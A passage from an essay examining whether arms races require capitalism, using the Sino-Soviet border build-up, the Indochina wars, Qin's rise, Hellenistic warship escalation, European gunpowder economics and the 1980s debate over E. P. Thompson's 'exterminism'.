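The Soviet Union added forces because of China. According to Gerson, it had 14 divisions near the Chinese border in 1965, only two of them ready for combat. By 1969 it had between 27 and 34, about half of them ready, with 270,000 to 290,000 men. Western estimates put the number above 40 divisions in the mid-1970s. From 1967 the Soviet army also placed nuclear missiles there with a range of 500 miles, too short to reach western Europe or the American mainland. In June 1969 Soviet bombers practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites.

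It is harder to show that China was arming against the Soviet Union. China had about 59 divisions along the border in 1969, but they were lightly armed and had to move on foot. China's bomb programme had begun with Soviet help, as a defence against the United States. By 1964 Mao was telling colleagues to prepare for war on two fronts. This may explain some of what China did with its bomb afterwards, but not the decision to build it.

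The best evidence of a Chinese response is the history of the DF-4 missile. John Lewis and Hua Di reported in a 1992 article on China's ballistic missiles that the missile's designers first meant it to reach the American base on Guam. After the fighting in 1969, they increased its range so that it could reach Moscow. China did not deploy it until about 1980, so it was a very slow response to the Soviet build-up.

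The contest model may explain why a weak state might not try to match a strong one. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, the best reply to an effort of 25 was to match it, but the best reply to an effort of 81 is only 9, and against 100 or more it is best to give up. The Soviet Union had built a huge arsenal to compete with the United States, and China could not hope to equal it. Chinese leaders relied instead on the threat of a long war against an enormous population, which cost them much less than tanks and missiles. Mao described this as the superiority of "man over weapons", an idea he may have emphasized more because China had fewer weapons.

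The years from 1965 to 1969 therefore look more like a one-sided build-up than an arms race. The following decade fits the definition better, because China was by then developing a missile to use against Moscow, but the race was slow and very unequal.

A Marxist could also point out that the most dangerous weapons on both sides came out of rivalry with the United States. Without that rivalry, there might have been no nuclear weapons in either country. This is a strong reply to anyone who claims that the case shows how socialist states would behave in a world without capitalism. It does less to explain why Soviet leaders moved missiles and hundreds of thousands of men to face a country that had no capitalists either. The case refutes the claim that a dangerous military rivalry needs a capitalist on at least one side, and it badly weakens the same claim about a full arms race.

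### Waltz on a world of socialist states

In *Man, the State, and War*, published in 1959 when the Soviet Union and China were still allies, Waltz argued that socialist states might fight each other. Many socialists reasoned that capitalist states cause wars, so socialist states would bring peace. Waltz objected that this follows only if capitalism is the sole cause of war. Marx had partly avoided the problem, because he expected states to disappear along with classes. But if the revolution left separate states in place, there would be no authority above them to settle their disputes or punish an attack. Each would have to decide for itself how dangerous the others were, and war would remain possible however well each was governed.

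The Soviet Union and China quarrelled over status and doctrine, and their soldiers died fighting over an island that was useful mainly for logging and drying fishing nets. Their dispute is good evidence against an argument a socialist could make, that states without capitalists would have nothing serious to fight over because they would not need to capture markets.

However, Waltz's argument explains only why war was possible. The Soviet Union and China also had no common authority above them in 1950, when they signed a treaty of alliance, or in 1957, when the Soviet Union agreed to give China a model atomic bomb. Because this condition never changed, it cannot explain why the allies became enemies. The explanation must come from the changes that historians of the split describe.

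It is also unclear whether a common authority would have helped. Soviet leaders thought they already led the communist movement, and much of the quarrel was about whether China had to accept this. When Brezhnev claimed the right to discipline other socialist states, Chinese leaders prepared for war. An authority can prevent a conflict only if the states under it accept it or are too weak to resist.

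### The wars of 1978–79

Clearer cases of war between socialist states soon followed in Indochina. Communists took full control of both Vietnam and Cambodia in 1975, and Cambodian forces were soon raiding Vietnamese villages. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and overthrew its government, a Chinese ally. China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally, in February 1979 to punish it, and withdrew its troops after about a month.

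Benedict Anderson, a scholar of Southeast Asia, opened *Imagined Communities* (1983) with the wars between Vietnam, Cambodia and China. He thought the Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969 could just about be explained in Marxist terms, for instance by calling the Soviet Union imperialist, but he did not think anyone could seriously explain the wars in Indochina that way. All three governments had come to power through their own revolutions, and they hardly tried to justify the bloodshed with Marxist theory. Anderson concluded that Marxists had failed to understand nationalism, and he wrote the rest of the book to explain it.

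His explanation and Waltz's have different implications for preventing conflict. Inspections and guarantees can reassure states that distrust each other, but they would help less if people value the nation for its own sake and want to settle old scores with its neighbours. Distrust and national feeling probably both contributed to the conflict in Indochina, since Vietnam feared encirclement by China and Cambodia, and Cambodia's leaders had long suspected Vietnam of wanting to dominate them.

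Cambodia's attack on a stronger neighbour is especially hard to explain by the profit motive, because its government had abolished money and markets. But these were wars rather than arms races. The armies fought mostly with weapons that larger powers had designed, and none of the three governments was trying to invent more dangerous weapons before the others did.

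## Arms competition before capitalism

China, Vietnam and Cambodia fought their wars inside what Wallerstein would call the capitalist world economy, which he dated from the sixteenth century. Two much older rivalries left enough evidence to test his view. During China's Warring States period, from roughly the fifth century BC to 221 BC, rival kingdoms fought until one conquered the rest. In the eastern Mediterranean, the kings who divided Alexander the Great's empire after his death in 323 BC competed to build ever larger warships.

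### Qin and its rivals

The Chinese states had once owed obedience to the Zhou kings, who lost their military power after a disastrous attack in 771 BC. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, by the political scientist Victoria Hui (2004), compares these states with those of Europe between 1495 and 1815. Waltz had cited the Warring States as evidence that states compete in much the same way everywhere. Hui agrees that the competition looks familiar, but Qin conquered all the other Chinese states, while Europe kept several great powers.

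In earlier centuries, Chinese nobles had done much of the fighting from chariots. By the fourth century BC, the larger states relied on masses of peasant infantry. Crossbows suited these armies because a farmer could learn to use one quickly. Iron spread unevenly. Archaeologists have found iron swords and armour in the northern state of Yan, while the clay soldiers near the tomb of Qin's first emperor carried mostly bronze weapons. Iron may have mattered more on farms, where better tools helped grow food for large armies. Rulers also built thick walls of pounded earth around their cities and long walls on their borders, and attackers responded with siege ladders and tunnels.

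Qin was one of the weaker powers at first, and between 419 and 385 BC it lost much land to its neighbour Wei. In 356 BC Shang Yang, a minister who had come from Wei, began to reform Qin. According to Hui, the reforms drew heavily on Wei's own, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. A new hierarchy of officials reached down to individual households, so the state could find the men who owed it taxes and military service. The state gave land to every registered man to increase the harvest, then taxed away almost everything a family produced beyond what it needed to live. One estimate puts the taxes at nearly two thirds of a household's output, though nobody has analysed the total systematically. Soldiers could earn land, honours and servants by winning, and they risked torture and death if they deserted or surrendered.

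Shang Yang's enemies had him killed in 338 BC, after his patron died, but Qin kept his reforms. By Hui's count, Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power between 656 and 357 BC. From 356 BC onwards, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those it started. The reforms probably explain much of the change, but Qin's rulers also bribed foreign officials, broke promises and attacked neighbours who were busy fighting each other.

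The other six leading states could have stopped Qin by acting together, and some of their statesmen proposed it. But they attacked each other in 27 of those 95 wars, because each hoped to take land from a weaker neighbour. They allied against Qin's attacks only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances. This fits the coordination explanation well, since all six would have been safer resisting together, but none could rely on the others. By 284 BC, when Qin was clearly the main threat, heavy defeats had left all of them except Zhao with few resources to copy Qin's reforms.

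The size of the armies is much less certain than the direction of change. Hui accepts that Qin sent 600,000 men against Chu in the 220s BC and uses the number to show how well Qin could mobilize its people. She puts the population of all the Warring States at about 20 million. If Qin ruled 12 million of them by then, 600,000 soldiers would have been one in every ten males, including children and old men. Napoleon also took about 600,000 men to Russia in 1812, but allies supplied half of them, so the French troops were only about one in forty French males. Qin may have managed this for a short time, but there is reason to suspect that the number is exaggerated. The historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century later, reported that Qin killed about 400,000 Zhao soldiers after they surrendered in 260 BC. Qin's commanders had a reason to inflate such numbers, because the state rewarded its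 soldiers for killing enemies.

Even if the true armies were a third as large, the states were clearly copying and outdoing each other's methods of war. Hui finds the same pattern in Dingxin Zhao's history of the Chinese state, *The Confucian-Legalist State*. In her review, she writes that Zhao traces the end of the old feudal order to "incessant warfare and Legalist reforms". Legalism was the school of thought that Shang Yang's policies came to represent.

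### Fives, sixteens and a forty

Greek warships were called "threes", "fives" and even "sixteens", probably after the number of files of rowers on each side. A three had three levels of oars with one man to an oar. A five probably also had three levels, with two men to each oar on the upper two and one man on the lowest. More than three levels would have been impractical, so builders of larger ships put more men on each oar. Memnon, a historian from the Black Sea city of Heraclea, described an "eight" with 100 rowers in each file, or 1,600 across both sides.

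| Ship | Crew | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Three | About 170 rowers | Ramming other ships |
| Five | About 300 rowers and up to 120 marines | Fleet battles, including those between Rome and Carthage |
| Sixteen | Unknown, but probably many hundreds | Probably attacks on harbours as well as prestige |
| Forty | More than 4,000 rowers and nearly 3,000 marines | Display |

Murray (2017), in *Hellenistic and Roman republican naval warfare technology*, dates the growth of warships from threes to thirties to between about 400 and 250 BC. It began in the west with the rivalry between Syracuse and Carthage, and Alexander's successors took it much further. Two of these successors, Antigonus, who ruled from Asia Minor, and Ptolemy, who held Egypt, fought for Cyprus in 306 BC. Plutarch, in *Life of Demetrius, 16*, writes that Antigonus's son Demetrius, who commanded his fleet, used 10 ships to shut 60 of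 Ptolemy's in a harbour, then took 180 to sea and routed the 150 that Ptolemy had brought himself.

Demetrius later became king of Macedon and planned a fleet of 500 ships, including a fifteen and a sixteen, sizes no one had seen before. Lysimachus, who ruled Thrace, provides the clearest case of one king responding to another. According to *Mark Antony's Last Throw* in the London Review of Books, Demetrius frightened him out of an attack by parading his fleet off the coast, and Lysimachus then built the giant eight that Memnon described. The article says this set off an arms race in ever bigger ships.

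Demetrius's descendants, the Antigonids, kept competing with the Ptolemies. According to Athenaeus's *The Deipnosophists*, a collection of dinner conversations written about AD 200, Ptolemy II (reigned 285–246 BC) had two thirties, a twenty and four thirteens. But 67 of his 112 ships of size five or above were sevens and nines, so the giants were a small part of the fleet. Athenaeus also mentions a sacred ship with which an Antigonus defeated Ptolemy's commanders near Cos. Ancient Ports Antiques identifies it with an "eighteen" that Demetrius's son Antigonus Gonatas dedicated to Apollo around 255 BC. If that is correct, at least one very large ship won a battle. The sequence from sixteen to eighteen, twenty and thirty looks like escalation, although we don't know exactly when the kings built each ship or what they knew about each other's plans.

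William Murray, a historian of ancient navies, argues in his book on the big ships that kings wanted them mostly for attacking ports. Historians used to think the ships served mainly as platforms from which marines and catapults fought other ships. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The Age of Titans* (2012) summarizes Murray's case. A large, strong ship could ram a harbour's defences as well as other ships, and once inside, it could attack the walls with catapults on its deck. Large fleets could also stop supplies from reaching a besieged city. This would explain the ships' size, because many of the cities the kings fought over were fortified ports. But the evidence about their design is too poor for anyone to be certain.

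Athenaeus quotes a lost description of Ptolemy IV's forty by Callixeinus of Rhodes, who gave its length as 280 cubits, or nearly 130 metres. It had seven rams and probably two hulls side by side, since it had two bows and two sterns. The longest oars were about 17 metres long, with lead in their handles to balance them, which Callixeinus claimed made them easy to use. However, Plutarch's *Life of Demetrius*, 43, calls the forty "merely for show", compares it to a building on land, and says it moved only with difficulty and danger. Both accounts could be right, since a well-balanced oar does not make a huge ship easy to steer. Plutarch also says that Demetrius's ships, unlike the forty, were fast and effective in war.

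Ptolemy IV came to the throne in 221 BC, decades after the main period of growth in ship size, and no rival is known to have built a bigger ship in response to his forty. The forty is better evidence of a king's wish to impress than of an arms race. Prestige and military use are harder to separate for the earlier ships. Alexander's successors had weak claims to their thrones, so a ship that frightened enemies could also help persuade subjects that its owner deserved to be king.

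The race to build bigger ships did not last. Murray attributes this to unsustainable costs and changing strategic priorities. Big ships also needed many smaller ones to protect them, and Rome, which came to dominate the Mediterranean, preferred to fight on land. The London Review of Books adds that a king could spend his money as he liked, but Roman aristocrats competed with each other for glory and did not want to pay for a massive navy. This change in who controlled spending seems to have slowed the building of expensive weapons, though Rome's victories also removed most of the rivals.

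### Trade and capitalism

A defender of the profit explanation could object that these societies had markets too. Alexander's successors paid mercenaries, merchants carried grain across the Mediterranean, and trade grew in China even as wars became larger. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* describes the same combination of expanding trade, mass infantry and a falling number of states in all three places.

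But a society can trade a great deal without being capitalist. A merchant in Alexandria might borrow money, buy a cargo and hope to sell it at a profit, while most people around him grew food for themselves, their landlord and the king. In a capitalist economy, most production depends on people who hire workers, buy materials and must reinvest their profits to keep up with competitors. By this standard neither society was capitalist, although historians disagree about how important markets were in the ancient world.

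Qin is the easier case because its strength came from taxes and compulsory service. Shang Yang distrusted merchants because he wanted people to farm and fight. Ptolemaic Egypt had more commerce, and Athenaeus says that Ptolemy II eagerly pursued every kind of manufacturing and trade. So a king could want profit as well as power. But he could also tax some of the best farmland in the ancient world, and he did not have to persuade investors that a warship like the thirty would pay for itself.

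The *Syracusia*, a giant ship built for King Hieron of Syracuse, shows how little commercial calculation might matter. According to a description quoted by Athenaeus, it carried grain, salted fish and wool, along with eight armed towers, a catapult, a gymnasium and gardens. Hieron then learned that no harbour in Sicily was large enough for it and that some were dangerous for any ship, so he gave it to the king of Egypt. A merchant who had to repay investors would presumably have checked the harbours before building the ship.

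Suppliers of timber, rope and pitch may have gained from these projects, and any lobbying they did would probably not appear in the sources. But we would need a lot of evidence to conclude that suppliers, rather than the kings themselves, drove the competition.

Qin is also a problem for Harman's test, which counts a rivalry as capitalist if it forces each side to keep reorganizing its production. Qin reorganized its farming to compete with its neighbours, copying one of them, so the test would make it look capitalist even though it was hostile to merchants. Harman could reply that Qin changed its system once and then mostly kept it, whereas modern states have to change theirs all the time. That distinction is reasonable, but it is about the speed of competition, and capitalism still doesn't explain the rivalry itself.

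If capitalism began when Wallerstein says it did, both cases are good evidence that states can compete in arms without a capitalist world economy. Some other world-systems theorists, including Andre Gunder Frank and Barry Gills, have traced the accumulation of capital back about 5,000 years. If that made all those societies capitalist, no early state could count as a counterexample.

### Commerce and better weapons

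A stronger reply is that capitalism may be responsible for the sustained improvement in weapons, which is largely what makes modern arms races dangerous. The ancient rivals mostly competed by using more men and building bigger versions of what they already had. Qin's infantry still used bronze weapons after two centuries of intense warfare, and the Mediterranean kings stopped enlarging their ships when the cost became too high. Sustained improvement may need merchants who can finance wars and suppliers who earn money by making better weapons.

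In *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), the historian William McNeill argued that rulers obtained most of their soldiers and weapons by command until about AD 1000, then increasingly bought them as trade grew. Italian cities in the fourteenth century taxed their trade and used the money to hire companies of soldiers under contract. The soldiers spent their pay locally, which supported more trade and more taxes. Gunmakers could sell to several governments, so a design that worked for one ruler soon became available to his enemies.

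McNeill did not think commerce alone was enough to keep weapons improving. China had a large market economy and an enormous iron industry in the eleventh century, and Chinese inventors developed gunpowder weapons. But officials there could restrict merchants who became too powerful. A European ruler who tried the same might drive bankers and gunmakers to a neighbouring state. Political division therefore protected the arms trade, which gave the divided states better weapons. McNeill also thought governments began to take back control in the 1880s, when navies started telling private firms what new weapons to invent. Soviet design bureaus later took state direction much further.

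The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *The politics and economics of Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, tries to explain why Europeans moved ahead in gunpowder technology, which began in China and which soldiers in Asia and the Ottoman Empire used expertly. He argues that European rulers fought in a repeated tournament that gave them unusually strong reasons to spend on gunpowder weapons. He does not think competition alone can explain Europe's lead, since other regions had competing states too.

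Hoffman's model resembles the contest model, but his rulers must first pay a fixed cost to set up an army and a tax system. In the earlier example, two equal rivals competed for a prize of 100, and each came out 25 ahead on average. If the fixed cost were more than 25, both would lose on average if they both entered, so there might be no war. Hoffman adds that rulers learn from fighting, so more military spending improves their technology faster. Improvement also requires a technology that can still get much better and the ability to copy what works for others. Chinese emperors often fought horsemen from the steppe, which taught them less about guns because early guns were not very useful against fast cavalry.

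Hoffman's main evidence is the price of weapons. In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011), he used records from England, France and Germany to argue that the military sector became rapidly more productive long before the industrial revolution. An earlier version, *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest*, reports that artillery, handguns and gunpowder all became relatively cheaper between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. Most of their prices also fell relative to the cost of their inputs.

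Comparing the price of a gun with the cost of its inputs is a good way to detect more efficient production. Suppose the metal, fuel and labour in a cannon become 50% more expensive over a century, but the cannon's price rises by only 20%. If gunmakers' profit margins haven't changed, they must be getting 25% more cannon from the same inputs, since 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. This method misses improvements in how well the guns shot, so it may understate progress. It could also overstate progress if margins shrank because gunmakers lost the power to overcharge. But a decline in gun prices relative to input costs over four centuries in three countries is hard to explain by shrinking margins alone.

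According to The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a review of Hoffman's book, European productivity in weapons grew much faster than the economy as a whole. The Ottomans fell behind partly because they relied on older technologies, such as cavalry and war galleys, and could not raise as much tax. EH.Net's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, another review of the book, accepts the evidence that European rulers collected more revenue per person and spent it on war, although the figures for China and elsewhere are patchy. It is more skeptical that military progress helped cause the industrial revolution, because military spending may also have taken money from civilian uses.

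Private finance did not always make states stronger. Hui argues that French and Habsburg rulers damaged themselves by relying on lenders and hired soldiers. They gave up future taxes for quick loans, and when they ran out of money their mercenaries mutinied. Qin controlled its resources better because it conscripted its own people. Hui makes an exception for Britain, whose system of public credit, developed around 1700, let it borrow heavily without losing control of its revenue.

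Hui mainly explains which states can conquer their neighbours, while Hoffman explains how weapons get better, so their arguments conflict less than it might seem and may even support each other. If weak finances kept European rulers from winning decisively, they also kept the tournament going and gave gunmakers more time to improve their products, whereas Qin's efficiency ended the competition in China.

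Europe had both commerce and political rivalry, so we can't fully separate their effects there. Japan offers a partial test. Its warlords adopted European guns in the 1540s and quickly learned to make and use them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family united the country after 1600, and for more than two centuries commerce grew while Japanese guns changed little. Profit-seeking merchants were apparently not enough to keep weapons improving without rival rulers to buy them. Tight restrictions on foreign trade may also have slowed improvement, but the end of the wars seems a more direct explanation.

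The European evidence still strongly suggests that economic institutions make a difference. Rulers with commercial suppliers and good credit seem to have improved their weapons faster and for longer than the ancient kings, who were just as eager to defeat each other. This supports the claim that capitalism can accelerate a race. It gives much weaker support to the claim that capitalism is needed to start one, because the buyers in Hoffman's tournament were rulers who wanted territory and glory, as Demetrius and the kings of Qin had.

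## The debate over exterminism

Kings such as Demetrius wanted territory and glory, and could sometimes win both with their warships. By 1980 the English historian E. P. Thompson thought that neither superpower could win anything with its nuclear weapons, yet both kept building more. Thompson, himself a Marxist, told other Marxists that neither profit nor imperialism could fully explain the buildup. He proposed the word "exterminism" for the features of a society, whatever its economic system, that push it towards mass extermination.

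### New missiles in Europe

On 12 December 1979 the NATO governments agreed to station new American nuclear missiles in western Europe. Most would be cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low to avoid radar. The governments said the missiles were a response to the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that could reach western European capitals, and offered to negotiate limits on both. Two weeks later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The United States had also failed to ratify its second agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles. In *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, the Welsh critic Raymond Williams lists these events among the reasons campaigns against nuclear weapons revived so quickly.

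Thompson was best known for his history of the English working class. He had left the Communist Party in 1956 over the Soviet invasion of Hungary and then joined the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which faded in the early 1960s. Berger and Wicke (2019) describe in *‘…Two Monstrous Antagonistic Structures’* how the NATO decision brought him back to campaigning almost full time. He was the main author of an April 1980 appeal to rid Europe, from Poland to Portugal, of nuclear weapons. His pamphlet *Protest and Survive* (1980) sold 50,000 copies in less than a year.

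Thompson set out his theory in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980), an essay for socialists who he thought were ignoring the danger. Many of them reasoned that only the West could be to blame for the arms race, because the Soviet Union had no profit motive. Thompson questioned this, since states and bureaucracies can have their own motives for arming.

### Thompson's argument

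Thompson accepted that the Cold War began from motives that historians would one day be able to explain, but he thought a conflict could develop in ways its original causes did not explain. European powers had built empires for markets and raw materials, and their rivalry then helped to cause the First World War, which destroyed several of the empires. He argued that the Cold War had similarly become self-generating, so identifying who started it no longer explained why it continued.

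Thompson's main evidence was timing. He reasoned that if each side armed only in response to the other, the build-up would slow when relations improved, but it continued through the calmer years of the 1970s. In 1973, for example, Edward Heath's government authorized Chevaline, a programme to improve the warheads on Britain's submarine missiles. The next two prime ministers continued it in secret, and Parliament heard about it only in January 1980. One motive, apparently, was to find work for the scientists at the Aldermaston weapons laboratory. The 1972 agreement limited the number of missiles, but American planners accepted it knowing that they could put several warheads on each one. The Soviet Union had developed its own multiple-warhead missiles by 1975. By Thompson's figures, the American and Soviet arsenals together grew from 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 to 14,200 in 1979.

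Timing is weaker evidence of inertia than it looks, because a new weapon can take ten years to develop. A missile that enters service in a calm year may be a response to an earlier crisis. Soviet leaders decided to match the American arsenal after the Cuban crisis of 1962, and their factories were still carrying out that decision a decade later. A programme that continued long after the threat behind it had gone would be better evidence. Biopreparat may be an example, since it grew after the United States gave up biological weapons, although Soviet officials may not have believed that the Americans had done so.

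Thompson then argued that the weapons system kept the process going, along with everything that supported it, including laboratories, factories, secret police and propaganda. He partly blamed arms companies, which lobbied hard, and cited the journalist Emma Rothschild's argument that military industries had led American growth after 1945 as cotton had led British growth in the industrial revolution. But in both the United States and the Soviet Union, the state was the customer, and weapons research began with officials' decisions. "We do not need the profit motive to bring us to extermination," he wrote, "although it helps." He thought ideology and bureaucratic habit helped more.

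He knew much less about how the Soviet side worked. He compared it to a badly run university whose engineering department is so powerful that it chooses the vice-chancellor, takes most of the research money and packs every committee. He relied on Holloway, who had described how design bureaus became attached to a weapon as they developed it and how factory managers wanted long production runs. This account fits fairly well with what later sources show about the Soviet missile industry.

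Thompson also thought that the two powers had grown alike, which he called isomorphism. Both governments kept their weapons secret and watched their own citizens. Each used hostility to the other to justify the weapons makers' privileges and to silence critics, through anti-communism in the United States and communist orthodoxy in the Soviet Union. Both were hostile to any country that looked for a third way between them. Thompson thought the common term "military-industrial complex", meaning an alliance of armed forces and arms makers with too much influence, understated the problem. He wrote that the superpowers "do not have military-industrial complexes: they are such complexes."

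Thompson's own figures suggest this is an exaggeration. He put military spending at 6–8% of world output since the Second World War, at least twice its share before either world war, but that left more than nine tenths for other things. He argued that a small sector could still set priorities for a whole society. In the American budget for 1981, research on one new missile, the MX, received more money than all research by three civilian departments and three health and environmental agencies combined. This is good evidence that weapons dominated government research, but weaker evidence that they dominated politics. Thompson accepted that Soviet officers had not decided the leadership struggles of 1953, 1955 and 1964.

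Thompson concluded that exterminism was "not a 'class issue': it is a human issue," because a nuclear war would kill workers and employers alike, and weapons makers in both systems had an interest in continuing the arms race. He therefore wanted the broadest possible alliance against the weapons makers, including churches, trade unionists and dissidents in eastern Europe, and he thought revolutionary slogans would only divide it.

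### Harman on competition

Chris Harman, who defended Cliff's theory of state capitalism, agreed that military competition had trapped the rulers on both sides. But in *Marxism and the Missiles* (1980) he denied that Marxists needed a new theory to explain this. Marx had already described capitalists as prisoners of their own system. An owner who stops investing will lose to competitors who continue, so even one who expects the system to end in disaster has to keep investing.

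Bukharin and Lenin had extended this to states, which armed to protect their companies' interests abroad. Harman thought this still explained American policy, because large American firms and banks depended on operations worldwide. He relied on Cliff's theory to explain the Soviet side, and added that Soviet rulers had also copied the West by seeking more resources beyond their borders.

Harman is right that people can be trapped in a competition that may ruin them all, and that Marx saw this long before nuclear weapons. But the coordination explanation accounts for the trap just as well, as with Cliff's theory, whether or not the states have companies to protect.

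His more distinctive claim was that a long economic boom and a stable balance of forces made better relations possible by the early 1960s, and that the economic crisis of the 1970s brought the old hostility back. Relations did worsen in the late 1970s, but the hydrogen bomb, the build-up during the Korean War and the Cuban crisis all came during the boom.

The two men disagreed most sharply about what to do. Harman accepted that the missiles threatened every class, but he thought people with property and senior positions would not fight the institutions they depended on. He argued that CND had failed the first time because it had no social force strong enough to stop the bomb makers. He pointed to the large Berlin factories in the First World War, where workers disliked the war but acted against it only after years of organizing around wages and union rights.

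Later events partly support each of them. Millions of people protested as part of the new peace movement, but NATO still deployed the missiles, as Harman might have expected. In 1987, however, the superpowers agreed to scrap those missiles, and no workers' revolution had forced them to.

### Davis and the purposes of nuclear weapons

*Exterminism and Cold War* (1982) collected Thompson's essay with replies by writers from several countries. One of them, the American Marxist Mike Davis, thought Thompson had made the arms race look more senseless than it was. In *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence* (1982), he described the Cold War as a conflict between social systems with incompatible interests. He argued that it would have happened even if nobody had invented nuclear weapons.

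Thompson claimed that many small causes, such as ambitious scientists, rivalry between the armed services and company profits, had together taken over two whole societies. Davis also objected that the theory did not explain how such scattered causes could have so large an effect. He noted that Thompson, a historian famous for stressing ordinary people's choices, had written about exterminism almost as if nobody had chosen it.

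A theory of the Cold War should also explain where its crises happened. Davis asked why American presidents had considered using nuclear weapons over Korea, Cuba and Vietnam. He answered that revolutions kept breaking out in poorer countries, where the United States wanted to intervene without Soviet interference. A limited number of nuclear weapons is enough to deter an attack on the country that owns them. Thousands more are useful if the aim is to frighten the other side out of interfering in a smaller war elsewhere, which Davis called extended deterrence. He quoted Eugene Rostow, the head of the American arms control agency, who had told the Senate that nuclear superiority should let the United States use military force "with comparative freedom."

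This is a strong objection, because American officials openly stated such purposes. One of Thompson's own examples also supports it. He wrote that NATO had adopted the strategy behind the new missiles by 1967, long before the missiles existed. If so, planners had a purpose in mind before they had the weapon, whereas inertia would more naturally lead laboratories to produce a weapon before planners found a use for it.

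Davis also rejected isomorphism. The Soviet Union had suffered repeated invasions, and the Second World War had devastated it while the American economy boomed. The United States kept missiles and bombers close to Soviet borders, while the Soviet Union had no similar bases near the United States. Davis thought such differences helped predict how each power would behave, and that Thompson obscured them by emphasizing the similarities.

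Davis's own theory does not fit some cases well. He claimed that Europe had seen no major war crisis since the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, but American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin in October 1961. More seriously, a conflict between capitalism and socialism does not explain why Soviet officials asked about bombing China's nuclear sites. Davis called China's later understanding with President Nixon an "unholy alliance," which expresses disapproval but doesn't explain why a socialist state wanted it.

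### Soviet reaction and deliberate choice

The Soviet dissidents Roy and Zhores Medvedev, who also contributed to the book, argued that Soviet arming was mainly a response to American moves. As critics of their government, they had no obvious wish to flatter it, and evidence from earlier decades, such as Stalin's decision on the hydrogen bomb, partly supports their view. Thompson similarly conceded that Soviet weapons development was more "reactive, imitative" than American development.

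It is harder to say whether this was still true by the 1970s. Thompson thought Soviet arming had sped up during that decade, while American arms spending levelled off after the Vietnam War. A defender of the Medvedevs could answer that the Soviet Union was still catching up. But a government that aims for equality must at some point decide that it has enough, and the SS-20, which Thompson called "totally unnecessary," suggests that Soviet leaders found this hard. Each side could probably have said truthfully that it was reacting to weapons the other had built in reaction to earlier ones.

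Williams raised a different objection, about technology. Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist, and Thompson had asked what kind of society the missile factories would give us. Williams asked who had given us the factories. Scientists had done much of the basic research on the atom for other reasons, but governments then chose to turn it into a bomb and pay for a whole system of weapons. The first of these governments were already destroying enemy cities from the air and wanted a more powerful way to do it.

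The history of the Soviet bomb supports him, since we know who signed the order and when. This counts against Thompson's remark that weapons "seem to grow of their own accord." It weakens Thompson's main claim less, because people can start something deliberately and later find it very difficult to stop.

Williams also worried that the campaign would not win the argument by repeating the horrors of nuclear war. In his view, people who defended nuclear weapons agreed that nuclear war would be horrible and used this to argue for deterrence. He also thought that the 1980 Labour Party conference gave politicians endless room for evasion by passing motions from three different disarmament campaigns.

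### A failed forecast and the exchange of 1990

In 1980 Thompson expected the superpowers to collide within two decades. He thought exterminism would probably reach its "historical destination," and that the arrival of cruise missiles in 1983 might be a point of no return. The missiles arrived on schedule, and the Cold War ended a few years later without a nuclear war.

The absence of nuclear war is only moderate evidence against Thompson's theory, because he was talking about probabilities. Suppose that someone in 1980 found his theory and a calmer one equally plausible, and that his implied a 70% chance of nuclear war by 2000 and the calmer one a 10% chance. Avoiding war was then three times as likely under the calmer theory (90% against 30%), so twenty years without nuclear war should have lowered this person's confidence in Thompson's theory from 50% to 25%, a large drop but not a refutation.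 The fact that political leaders changed direction is stronger evidence against the theory, because Thompson had feared that the drift towards war was becoming irreversible, though he said he hoped to be proved wrong.

Fred Halliday, an Irish scholar of international relations who had also contributed to the 1982 book, thought events had settled the debate. In *The ends of Cold War* (1990), he argued that the Cold War had ended with one system collapsing and capitalism winning, not with the two systems growing alike or agreeing a truce. He took this as proof that it had always been a conflict between social systems. He contrasted his view with that of a school that included Thompson and the British arms specialist Mary Kaldor. In his account, they believed that rulers on both sides used the conflict to control their own people, and that it concealed a "homology," or similarity of structure,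 between the two systems.

Thompson objected in a reply, also titled *The Ends of Cold War*, that this lumped together very different writers and that he had never used the word "homology." He had written about reciprocity, in which each side's weapons, secrecy and hostility encouraged the other's. The distinction matters, since two rivals can provoke each other without becoming similar. But it is not a full defence, because he had also used "isomorphism," which means almost the same thing.

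Thompson admitted that critics were right to the extent that he had made exterminism sound like a process with a fixed outcome. He explained that he had written the essay early in 1980, before a mass peace movement existed, to shake Marxists out of inaction. He asked readers to judge him also by a lecture from the following year, *Beyond the Cold War*, which he thought had anticipated the events of 1989.

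In the lecture, as Davis quotes it, Thompson said that the Cold War was now "about itself" and could end only through the destruction of European civilization or the "reunification of European political culture." The lecture was more accurate than his essay, because people in eastern Europe did end the division of the continent, mostly peacefully. But he also expected "immense differences in social system" to remain afterwards. Halliday had the better argument on that point, since the new governments soon began to introduce capitalism.

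Halliday's proof has a weakness too. A race between two rivals ends when one of them collapses, whatever the race was about, so the Soviet collapse can't show that the difference between capitalism and communism caused the arms race. The timing also weakens his argument, because the superpowers agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles in 1987, while communist parties still ruled the Soviet Union and all its European allies.

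The two also disagreed about the peace movement. Halliday doubted that it had played a major part, since no NATO country had elected a government that opposed the missiles. That is good evidence about its influence on western elections, but the movement may still have influenced Soviet leaders or people in eastern Europe.

### Whether exterminism is a third explanation

Thompson thought an arms race so dangerous to both sides had to be irrational. But in the earlier example, two states could each choose sensibly and still end up with a result that both disliked. Davis similarly wrote that rational interests had often led to irrational outcomes. If exterminism meant only that the race harmed everyone in it, the coordination explanation would already cover it.

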